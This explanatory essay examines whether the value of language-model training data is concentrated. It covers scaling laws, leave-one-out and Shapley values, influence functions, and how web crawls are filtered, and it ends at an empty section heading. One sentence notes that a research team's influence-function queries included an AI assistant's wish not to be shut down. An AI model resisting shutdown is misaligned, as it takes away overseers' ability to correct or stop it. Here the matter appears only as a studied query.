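# Is the value of training data concentrated enough to matter for data governance?

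## What does it mean for the value of training data to be concentrated?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (the unit of text a model reads, usually a word or part of one). Developers use this ability to build chat assistants, coding agents and other products. The model gets this ability from its training data, which consists of web pages, books, computer code, scientific papers, text that other models wrote, and much smaller sets of exercises with worked answers or automatic grading.

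Some training data contributes more than other data to what a model can do. The value of training data is concentrated to the degree that a small share of the items, sources or owners accounts for a large share of it. If a handful of collections made the difference between a strong model and a weak one, their owners could charge a high price, and a government that wanted to steer AI development could start with those collections. Owners and governments would both have a much harder time if the value were spread thinly over billions of pages.

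### What goes in at each stage

Developers train a model in stages, and the first and longest is pretraining. The model reads a very large amount of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of internal numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts the next token a little better. In 2026, pretraining uses tens of trillions of tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 33 trillion for the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Reflection, an American company, used 23.8 trillion for its model Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), English web pages and computer code each supplied about 35 percent of these, science and technical material 24 percent, and web pages in other languages 5 percent. Only 13.7 trillion of the tokens were distinct. The model went through the code 2.3 times on average and the English web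 pages 1.5 times, partly to supply enough tokens for the run and partly because Reflection wanted it to see selected valuable data again. Models also write some of the text used in pretraining. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from a university team in Abu Dhabi, describes a pretraining corpus with about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, meaning tokens that a model wrote or rewrote.

Late in pretraining, or just after it, many developers switch to more carefully selected text. This phase is usually called mid-training, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines as any phase between pretraining and post-training. It typically mixes code, mathematics and instructions into general text. About three quarters of the way through pretraining the model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA switched from a mixture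 that favoured variety to one that favoured quality. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on 10 trillion tokens, then on another trillion from the same corpus after a much stricter quality filter.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into something people can use. It uses worked examples for the model to imitate, human ratings, and graded tasks. The graded tasks are used for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a checker scores the attempt, and an algorithm makes successful behaviour more likely. The table gives token counts for three models whose developers publish figures for every stage. The numbers for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 come from a compilation in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

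| Model | Pretraining | Late phase | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon (largest model) | 15.1 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 330 billion (worked examples only) |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion |
| Olmo 3 | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion |

By this count, the last stage is between 0.5% and a little over 2% of the size of the first. But a token count hardly captures the outside input to the last stage. In Reflection's graded-task training, the model itself generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks, and the outside input was the tasks and the means of checking them.

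The repeated code, the stricter second filter and the small final stage suggest that developers think some text is worth far more than other text. They base such choices on trial runs, so their judgement is informed, but it does not show how large the differences are.

### Loss, benchmarks and compute

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long text. A model that gave the right token a probability of one in seven every time would have a loss of about 1.95 (the natural logarithm of 7). Its perplexity, which is the same quantity on another scale, would be 7, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress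 across companies.

Pretraining loss is an incomplete measure of what data is worth because it misses gains made after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, puts their capability scores at 127 and 149 and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

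Benchmarks test the finished model. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) defines a benchmark as a set of inputs with desired outputs and a scoring method. One benchmark includes a question about how many metres a boy runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. Another includes a request for a quiz about gigabytes that uses the word "pangolin" at least three times.

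Compute is the number of arithmetic operations performed. A common approximation for training is six operations per parameter per token. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its parameters for each token, so pretraining it on 23.8 trillion tokens took roughly 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

### Why one more token is worth so little

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, amount of data and compute. The standard one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models and fitted this to the results:

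L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable even to an ideal reader. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by its limited training data. A, B, a and b are fitted constants. The original values were off because the fitting program had stopped too early. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

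With those constants, the data term is 2085.43/D^0.3658, which comes to 0.085 at 1 trillion tokens, 0.037 at 10 trillion and 0.028 at 20 trillion. Every doubling of the data cuts the term by about 22 percent. Going from 1 trillion tokens to 2 trillion lowers the loss by 0.019, while going from 10 trillion to 20 trillion lowers it by only 0.008, despite adding ten times as much text. The benefit of a single extra token falls faster, because the size of the term's derivative is proportional to 1/D^1.3658. With ten times as much data already in hand, one more token lowers the loss by about a twenty-third as much.

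Suppose an owner withdraws 1 percent of a 20-trillion-token corpus, or 200 billion tokens, which is far more than any publisher's archive contains. If the text is of average quality, the formula predicts that the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model would rise by about 0.0001, from about 1.93. Removing half the corpus would raise it by 0.008.

These figures need some care. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on at most about 500 billion tokens, so 20 trillion lies forty times beyond their data, and they assumed fresh text throughout, whereas Beam saw much of its text more than once. The shape of the formula seems to be in decent health: *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a refined version, still uses the standard law as its baseline, and on one large collection of training runs the two explain 99.8 and 99.5 percent of the variation in loss. It would also be a mistake to dismiss a change in loss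 because it is small in absolute terms. OpenAI measures its models on a held-out sample of its own code, and there the loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, according to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, from the evaluation group METR. It has fallen about seven times faster since. (Loss on code and loss on general text are not on the same footing, so one cannot convert 0.008 into months of progress.)

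The more serious limitation is that D is only a count of tokens. The formula treats a page of a physics textbook and an equally long page of hotel reviews the same. It therefore implies that one more average token is worth almost nothing, but doesn't show whether some tokens are worth much more than average.

There is good evidence that the choice of training corpus matters a lot. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public corpora and published model recipes from 2019 to 2025. Moving from the oldest corpus to the newest gave the same benchmark performance with a twelfth of the compute, while moving from the oldest recipe to the newest cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han suspect that large models gain less from careful selection because they have the capacity to absorb mediocre text along with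 the good. But even when the corpus as a whole matters enormously, almost any small random piece of it can have very little effect.

### Documents, kinds of source, owners

The natural measure of training data's value is marginal value, which is how much worse a model becomes when a developer leaves out one item, or a group of items, and keeps everything else. Retraining a large model for each omitted item would be too expensive, so researchers mostly estimate the effect with attribution methods. The marginal value of a group can differ from the sum of its items' marginal values. For example, if a corpus contains two copies of the only good manual for some machine, dropping either copy does nothing, but dropping both removes the knowledge.

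The value of a body of text also depends on which ability is measured. Liu and colleagues gave a 1-billion-parameter model different mid-training mixtures before training it further on several tasks. A mixture with 20 percent code lowered the model's loss on Python code from 2.174 to 1.888, and its loss on school mathematics problems from 0.942 to 0.927. A mixture with mathematics lowered the loss on the mathematics problems from 0.942 to 0.851 but did not change the loss on Python code. A body of text can be nearly indispensable for one ability and useless for another, so a claim about concentration means little unless the ability is specified.

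Value can be concentrated in a few documents, in a few kinds of source (news, code, textbooks) or among a few owners, and people who argue about concentration often switch between these meanings. A hypothetical corpus of 1,000 documents, with ten kinds of source and ten owners, can show the difference. For simplicity, we assume that the value of a group of documents is the sum of their individual values.

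In the first version, ten documents account for 90 percent of the value. Each comes from a different kind of source and has a different owner, and everything else is evenly distributed. In the second, every document is worth the same, but 900 of them are textbook chapters, and each owner has 100 documents. In the third, documents are again equal in value and each kind of source supplies 100, but one owner holds 900, drawn equally from all ten kinds.

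| Share of total value | Best ten documents | Largest kind of source | Largest owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Second version | 1% | 90% | 10% |
| Third version | 1% | 10% | 90% |

Only the third corpus has someone who controls the supply, but a researcher who measured only documents would find value highly concentrated in the first and spread evenly across the other two. Evidence that a few documents matter most does not show that a few companies do. Evidence that code matters a great deal does not show this either, since the code may belong to millions of programmers.

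"Owner" here means whoever can grant or refuse access, who is often not the author. Reddit, for example, sells licences to posts that its users wrote.

### From concentration to control

Even the dominant owner in the third version may have no power. The developer can use another collection if it would teach the model the same things, and a refusal changes little if copies are already in circulation. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) traces both problems to the economic properties of data. One developer's use of a text leaves just as much of it for the next, and data is easy to copy even though an owner can restrict access. Public collections such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, also hold down the price of private ones by serving as substitutes. A dataset's value also depends on what data the buyer already has.

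Data governance is the set of rules and agreements on who may collect, use, sell or withhold training data, and who must disclose it. Some proposals are meant to get authors and publishers paid. Others concern consent, such as the right to keep one's website or personal data out of training. Disclosure proposals would let outsiders find out what a model was trained on, and safety proposals would keep dangerous material, such as information on biological weapons, away from models.

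Whether control over data gives anyone a real hold over frontier AI depends on a test with four parts. The data must be:

1. Valuable. A model gets noticeably worse at something that matters when its developer leaves the data out. A town's old parking records may be unique and under lock and key, but nobody would miss them.
2. Hard to replace. The developer cannot repair the damage with other material, whether bought, freely available, newly commissioned or synthetic. One newspaper's report of an election result fails here, because dozens of other outlets carry the same facts.
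3. Held by few. One party, or a group small enough to act together, decides over most of it. Private family letters might jointly teach a model something that no public text does, but each household controls only its own box. (How far such scattered owners could bargain as a group is a separate matter.)
4. Excludable. The holder can in practice keep developers from using the data, by law or by technical means. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the structures of biological molecules, may well meet the other conditions, but anyone can download it.

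All four are matters of degree, and they can change. Websites that once allowed all crawlers now often refuse those from AI companies. This makes the websites' new material more excludable but doesn't affect the copies that developers already have.

Some aims of data governance also depend on the test more than others. An owner who wants a high price needs all four conditions. Consent and disclosure can be worth having for their own sake, even for data whose removal would barely affect any model, though in that case neither will do much to change what models can do. For dangerous material, "valuable" means useful for learning a single harmful skill, and the third condition depends less on how many people own the relevant texts than on whether the texts are few enough for a developer to find them all.

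## How unevenly do single documents contribute, and how is that measured?

Researchers call the marginal value of a single document its leave-one-out value. If v(S) is the quality of a model trained on the set of documents S, and D is the full corpus, the leave-one-out value of a document x is

v(D) − v(D without x)

This number matters to an owner who threatens to withdraw alone, because it measures what the developer would lose. Meta used a figure of this kind for single books in its argument in the copyright case Kadrey v. Meta. When documents overlap, however, the number is a poor guide to how value is distributed.

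Suppose a corpus consists of three archives. Archives A and B hold the same facts, which add 10 points to a benchmark score, and archive C holds facts found nowhere else, which add 4. Removing only A or only B doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 10. Removing C lowers it by 4. The leave-one-out values of A, B and C are therefore 0, 0 and 4. These values make C look like the only archive that matters, and they add up to 4, although the three archives together add 14 points.

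### The Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed another way to divide a joint result. Applied to a corpus, his method adds one archive at a time, records how much each archive adds to the result, and averages each archive's contributions over every possible order (six orders for three archives).

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 0 | 4 |
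| A, C, B | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 14. For a corpus of n items, the general formula is

Shapley value of x = sum over all sets S without x of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with x) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of items in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before x. Archive A adds something only if it arrives first (a share of 1/3) or after C alone (1/6), so its value is (1/3 + 1/6) × 10 = 5. Leave-one-out is a special case of the same kind of sum, as Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, point out: it puts all the weight on the largest possible S, the corpus with only x missing.

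C holds all of the measured value by leave-one-out and 29 percent by Shapley. Both figures are valid. The Shapley value divides credit among the archives, while leave-one-out measures how many points a developer would lose if one archive refused. If ten archives held A's facts instead of two, each would have a Shapley value of 1 and a leave-one-out value of 0. If a single company bought both A and B, it could take away 10 points by refusing, although neither archive could have taken away any by refusing alone before the purchase.

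The Shapley value takes even more compute than leave-one-out. Calculating it exactly requires a training run for every subset of the corpus, including the empty set, which means 8 runs for three documents and over a billion for thirty. Researchers can sample subsets instead, but Choe and colleagues note that this still takes so many runs that it is hardly feasible even for small models.

### Influence functions

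An influence function uses a single trained model to estimate a document's effect. Statisticians devised the method in the 1970s, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues were the first to make it work for large language models, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

The derivation starts from the quantity that training tries to make small, the average loss over n training passages. Give one passage z a little extra weight, ε:

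(1/n) × (sum of the losses on all n passages) + ε × (loss on z)

Setting ε to 1/n amounts to adding a second copy of z, and setting it to −1/n amounts to removing z. When training has reached a minimum, the gradient of this expression (the list of its slopes with respect to every parameter) is zero. If ε rises slightly, the parameters θ have to shift until the slopes cancel again. Differentiating that condition gives the rate of the shift:

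dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, or the push that z exerts on each parameter. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how stiffly the rest of the data hold the parameters in place, and multiplying by its inverse turns the push into a movement. To get from parameters to behaviour, let f be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to some answer, and let g(f) be its gradient. Then

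influence of z on the answer = −g(f)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Multiplying this by 1/n gives the estimated change in f from one more copy of z.

The formula can be checked by hand when the model is a single number, chosen to minimise half its average squared distance to 100 data points. That number is their mean, say 50, and H is 1. For a new data point of 60, g(z) is 50 − 60 = −10, so the formula predicts that adding the point will raise the mean by 10/100, or 0.1. The true new mean is 5,060/101, a rise of 0.099.

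This calculation is much harder for language models. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many different parameter settings may fit the data equally well. For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues replaced H with an approximation that treats the layers as independent. They counted only the parameters in the feed-forward blocks, leaving out the attention mechanism that relates tokens to one another.

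Even then, someone has to compute a gradient for every document of interest, which takes roughly as much computation as training on those documents again. Choe and colleagues reduce the computation needed for repeated questions by compressing and storing each gradient. For the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3 and a billion tokens of web text, the stored gradients took up 3.5 terabytes. Comparing them with new answers was up to 6,500 times faster than using the method of Grosse and colleagues, which would have needed 11,300 hours on a graphics processor for 256 answers. In tests on small models, the compressed version was only slightly less accurate.

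### The top one percent

Grosse and colleagues studied four models, with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. A typical query paired the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" with the completion "the Consumer Price Index". Other queries involved stored facts, sums, computer code or an AI assistant's wish not to be shut down. For each query, the researchers scanned millions of 512-token passages from the pretraining data and scored each passage's influence on the completion.

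The scores were very uneven. For most queries, the 500 highest scores in a scan of over five million passages followed a power law, in which each doubling of the score cuts the number of passages above it by the same factor. Extreme values are much more common under a power law than under a bell curve. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of passages supplied 12 to 52 percent of all positive influence, depending on the query.

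But 1 percent of five million passages is still 50,000 passages, and each had little influence. An influence of 1 means one more copy of the passage would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, making the completion about 2.7 times as likely. In the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted for the 52-billion-parameter model, no passage scored above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. For comparison, an untrained model that chooses evenly among 50,000 tokens gives any 50-token completion a log-probability of about −540. If a trained model gives it −50, training has raised the log-probability by 490. Grosse and colleagues concluded that these completions depended on a great many passages together.

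Low scores could also come from duplication. Archives A and B each had a leave-one-out value of zero because they were copies of each other. Similarly, if a model learned an answer from a hundred copies of one text, any single copy would show little influence. Which explanation is right matters a great deal to an owner who holds all hundred copies, but not to an owner who holds only one.

Single passages also seem to have less influence on larger models. The table gives the influence scores of passages that Grosse and colleagues chose to display, usually those ranked at or near the top.

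| Completion | 810-million-parameter model | 52-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Joke biography of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | 2.570 | 0.096 |
| Refusal to trade harmlessness for helpfulness | 0.681 | 0.126 |
| Word problem about selling clips | 0.411 | 0.081 |
| Code for a binary search | 0.149 | 0.015 |
| The Consumer Price Index | 0.122 | 0.055 |

The small model's top passages often just shared words with the query. For the joke biography, which mentions the band Nickelback, its top passage was about a Nickelback song. The large model's top passage was a comic account of Scottish islands dealing with Brexit, which resembles the biography in style but not in vocabulary. Since many texts share a style, a model that learns from stylistic similarities should depend less on any one text. The five examples are consistent with each other, but they are too few to establish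 a trend.

Grosse and colleagues called the measure behind the 12 to 52 percent range very crude and suspected that it understates concentration. It counts only positive influence, although a passage can also make a completion less likely. Suppose that the top passages contribute 10 units, while the many other passages raise and lower the completion's likelihood at random, contributing +40 and −38. The top passages then supply 10 of 50 units (20 percent) of the positive influence, but 10 of 12 (83 percent) of the net influence. Grosse and colleagues knew of no good way to correct for this.

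### From one answer to all answers

These percentages describe a single answer. A few documents can supply much of the influence on each answer even if all documents contribute equally overall. Suppose 100 questions are put to a model trained on 10,000 documents. For each question, a top group of 100 documents (1 percent of the corpus) shares half of the influence evenly, and the other 9,900 share the rest evenly. If no document is in the top group for more than one question, each is in it exactly once, so all documents have the same total influence. The top 1 percent of documents then accounts for 1 percent of the total, compared with 50 percent if the top group is the same for every question.

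So whether the same documents influence answers to different questions matters as much as how unevenly documents influence each answer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested this on two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million pretraining documents for their influence on answers to 40 factual and 40 simple mathematical questions per model, then checked whether documents that scored high for one question also scored high for another.

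For most pairs of factual questions, the documents' scores were not correlated. The documents that help a model name the tallest mountain, for example, do not help it say when a library opened. Scores were clearly correlated for mathematical questions of the same type, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, so the same documents helped even when the numbers changed. Many of the high-scoring documents demonstrated the procedure as a formula or code. In the 35-billion-parameter model, eight such documents appeared 51 times among the top 100 documents for 20 slope questions. Scores for questions of different mathematical types, however, showed little correlation.

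This places real models somewhere between the two extremes of the example. A document that teaches a procedure helps with many questions, while one that teaches a fact mostly helps with questions about that fact. Both kinds may be easy to replace, since the slope formula, for example, is in many textbooks. Ruis and colleagues also found that, for the same amount of information in the answer, the models usually relied less on individual documents for mathematics than for facts. The 500 most influential documents for a factual question contained its answer 55 percent of the time for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger. Those for a mathematical question almost never contained the answer, even though many of the intermediate results appeared elsewhere in the sample.

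In the larger model, however, the top documents held a slightly bigger share of positive influence for mathematics than for facts. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times before it memorises it, which would spread influence across more documents. They also warn that the difference may be noise. There is some reason to think so, because the mathematical question with the most concentrated influence had a highest-ranked document that was unrelated to it.

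The overlap was greater at the level of sources. Material from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, appeared among the top documents for mathematical questions about ten times as often as its share of the training data would predict, and other code about twice as often. Both were also over-represented among the documents that made the right answers less likely, so code has a large effect on mathematical answers but doesn't always help.

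A sample of 5 million documents could miss the few that matter. Ruis and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the top documents they found were plainly relevant. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, avoided the problem for facts by searching all of the training text. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text, divided into 365 million passages. They stored a compressed gradient for each passage, which took 87 terabytes in total. They then compared their influence method with ordinary keyword search on 5,415 facts.

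Keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact, with at least one in its top ten for 84.5 percent of the facts, against 51.5 percent for the influence method. But when Chang and colleagues trained the model for one more step on each retrieved passage, the influence method's passages raised the probability of the right answer over 2.5 times as much. The passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most affect the model's answer. For instance, the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top-ranked passage was about a Californian professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model had apparently learned to associate the name with Ethiopia and guessed the capital.

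So an owner cannot prove that a page contributed to an answer just by showing that the page contains it. Some of the credit belongs to the many people who wrote about related names and places without mentioning the fact. Chang and colleagues found that the gap narrows as models grow and train for longer, so for frontier models the passages that state a fact may deserve more of the credit than they do here.

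Since 2023, researchers have focused more on larger corpora and better tests than on larger models. The 52-billion-parameter model still seems to be the largest with a published distribution of influence over pretraining passages, and it was already well behind the best models of its day.

### How value changes with the corpus and over training

The scaling law describes how the value of an average token falls as the corpus grows. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, measured how quickly the value of individual items falls. They took 1,000 film reviews and trained simple classifiers to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, with and without each review, on random training sets of 100 to 1,000 others. The average value of a review z in a training set of size k closely followed

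value of z ≈ c(z) / k^α(z)

where both the starting level c and the exponent α depend on the review. The exponents often lay between 1 and 1.5. At an exponent of 1, a training set ten times as large makes a review worth a tenth as much. At 1.5, it makes the review worth about a thirty-second as much. The scaling law for language models implies an exponent of 1.37 for an average token, which is in the same range.

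Because the exponents differ, inequality can grow while every value falls. Suppose two documents are equally valuable in one corpus, and the first has an exponent of 1 and the second 1.5. In a corpus a hundred times as large, the first loses 99 percent of its value and the second 99.9 percent, so the first is now worth ten times as much as the second. The values in a very large corpus could therefore be highly unequal but all negligible. Covert and colleagues tested this scaling only on classifiers and small neural networks with modest training sets, such as 1,000 film reviews, so it may not hold for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

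Influence also depends on when a model reads a text. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, did not choose any particular answer to explain. They measured how much closer each training step brought the parameters to their final values:

contribution of a step = (squared distance to the final parameters before the step) − (squared distance after it)

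One study measured how far each training step moved a model towards its final state and divided that movement among the texts used in the step. It applied this method to 18 training runs of the open Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, literary texts moved the models towards their final state more than scientific and technical texts did. Later, the order reversed. Texts that pulled a model away from its final state were rare for the first half of training, but in the 1.4-billion-parameter model they made up 8 to 10 percent near the end.

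Contributions differed mildly between easy and hard texts. Nishida and colleagues sorted texts into five equal groups by how hard they were for a trained model to predict. In the middle of training, the hardest group supplied about 25 percent of the contribution and the easiest about 15 percent, where equal contributions would be 20 percent each. These shares are not comparable with the 12 to 52 percent above, because Nishida and colleagues first rescaled the contributions to a fixed range, which can hide extreme values. The contributions also measure movement towards the final parameters, which is not the same as ability. The early results are the least reliable, because in a check on the smallest model, the shortcut used to compute contributions correlated with the exact figures at 0.62 early in training and 0.95 late.

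If a text's contribution depends on what the model has already learned, its score in one model does not show how much it would contribute to the next. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has that ability, and that data that has done little so far may become useful later. Developers seem to act on a similar idea when they save selected text for the end of pretraining.

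### How far can one trust the scores?

All the findings about large models in this section rest on estimates. Grosse and colleagues found it impractical to check theirs by retraining, so they compared their scores with a more modest target, the change that would result from adjusting the model towards a passage while keeping its parameters and other outputs close to their original values. The scores matched that target well, but Grosse and colleagues left open whether the target matches what would have happened in a different training run.

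Several studies from 2026 did retrain, on smaller models. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested a related family of methods, which follow an example's effect through the remaining steps of training. They removed single examples from the step in which the model used them, repeated the rest of the run, and compared the true effects with the estimates. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in post-training, the rank correlation (1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for a useless one) was between 0.16 and 0.33, mainly because the formulas assumed a simpler training algorithm than developers use. Correcting this raised the correlation to between 0.28 and 0.67. In tests on small image classifiers, the estimates were less accurate when training steps were larger and when more training followed the example, which suggests they may be poor for pretraining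 runs with hundreds of thousands of steps.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions in *Under the Influence*. They removed all the sentences they could find that showed a certain grammatical pattern or mentioned the two parties to a fact (Warsaw and Poland, say), and trained models with and without them. For the cases that only the full model got right, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences near the top. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86 percent of the ten top-ranked sentences showed the pattern, but for another only 30 percent did. For facts, at best 35 percent of the top ten mentioned both parties in one corpus and 26 percent in another. Both figures are far better than chance in a pool of five million sentences. Many of the other top-ranked sentences mentioned one of the parties, and some of those may have helped the model,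 as the professor's name did.

Their retraining also produced a result that doesn't depend on influence functions. Removing the sentences behind the facts lowered the models' accuracy on those facts by only 3 to 4 percentage points, from initial accuracies of about 19 and 21 percent. The models were small and the questions were multiple-choice, so some of the remaining right answers were probably good guesses. Still, this is direct evidence that a model can often do without the sentences that seem most relevant.

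Other tests are more favourable. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that, for 15 grammatical patterns, removing the most influential indirect evidence hurt a model more than removing the same number of random sentences. Ruis and colleagues found much the same when they removed influential examples from post-training data. Retraining very small models for the grammar study took about 5,700 GPU hours, which helps explain why nobody has done it for large ones. Benchmarks disagree on whether influence methods beat keyword search, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which uses invented facts so that the documents that taught them are known for certain.

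Errors in the scores would matter most for schemes that single out particular documents, such as paying authors by attribution, because scores can have roughly the right distribution and still rank the wrong documents highest. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such payments could be unfair.

Measurement errors could also make influence look more or less concentrated than it is. Random errors give small positive scores to irrelevant passages, which makes influence look more evenly spread. Outliers make it look more concentrated. Choe and colleagues found that uncorrected influence functions often rank passages with unusually large gradients at the top, whatever the question. When Chang and colleagues corrected for this, a passage stating the fact appeared in the top ten for 39 percent of facts, compared with 1.5 percent without the correction. Because the same irrelevant passages can rank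 at the top for many different questions, these errors would also exaggerate concentration across all answers. The range of 12 to 52 percent is evidence that influence on a single answer is very uneven, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

The finding that no single passage matters much to an answer is better supported. Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the corpus and included only part of each model in their calculations, so they could have missed large effects. But the scaling law, the falling values that Covert and colleagues measured, and the small loss from removing whole sets of fact-bearing sentences all support the finding, and none of them relies on influence functions.

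The scores of individual documents do not add up to the effect of removing them together, so none of this shows what a large group of documents is worth. Matlin and colleagues discuss an experiment by Zachary Coalson and colleagues, who used influence functions to find the documents that made a small model produce toxic text. Dropping the top 10 percent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent, no more than one would expect if every document contributed equally. Dropping half of them reduced it by 33 percent and made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Coalson and colleagues then discouraged the model from learning roughly 2 percent of the tokens, chosen using a refined version of the same scores. This cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10, with little harm to the model's fluency. The influence was concentrated in short stretches of text scattered over many documents.

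## How much of the web can be thrown away before a model gets worse?

About 98 percent of a raw web crawl can be thrown away before a model gets worse, at the training budgets researchers have tried. Developers directly test the value of large groups of documents whenever they build a corpus. They discard most of the text, train models on the rest, and see whether the models improve. Two of the best-documented open datasets keep only 1 to 2 percent of a raw crawl, and models trained on them do better than models trained on looser selections. But most of the discarded text is spam, copies or text in other languages, so the 98 percent figure is a poor measure of how much the readable pages differ in value.

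### From web crawl to training set

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, which held over 250 billion pages by early 2024, according to *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024). A program first has to separate the text of each page from its menus, cookie notices and layout code. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared three extraction methods by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the output of each. The models were scored on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. The model trained on the plain text that Common Crawl supplies scored 20.7. Two stricter extraction programs raised the score to 24.1 and 24.5, without any contribution from the websites' owners.

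*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts for the steps that follow.

| Stage | Web documents | Share of the crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Raw crawl | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| After rules on spam, length, repetition and language | 38.7 billion | 15.3% |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
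| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| Final training mixture | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

The rules drop pages from known spam and adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages full of symbols or repeated lines, and every page that a small classifier does not recognise as English. Next, a program computes a fingerprint of each document's text and keeps one document per fingerprint. A looser comparison catches near-copies, such as the same article under another site's header. Another program then cuts passages of 500 bytes or more that recur in the corpus, which removes 14 percent of the text but few whole documents. Finally, classifiers sort the documents into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, and the developers decide how much to take from each of the 480 groups. (The last row of the table appears to count a document again each time training repeats it, so the number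 of distinct documents is probably lower.)

Of the 249 billion documents removed, 86 percent fail the rules and 12 percent are copies. Less than 3 percent are removed because of their topic or quality tier, although that last step still drops about two thirds of the documents that reach it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that an English filter alone leaves only 28 percent of Common Crawl's tokens. Even an excellent page in Polish does little for a model that developers test in English.

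Text removed as a duplicate can be better than the text that is kept. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) first removed near-copies across all 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, starting with the newest, and found that this barely improved their models. In a snapshot from 2013, about 31 billion tokens survived, and a model trained on them did worse than one trained on the text that had been removed. The surviving text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages tend to stay online and appear in many crawls, so a page that appears only once is more likely to be junk. Penedo and colleagues switched to removing copies within each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion.

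Widely copied text is often valuable, but each owner's copy is easy to replace because there are others, as with archives A and B in the earlier example.

### Sorting the readable pages

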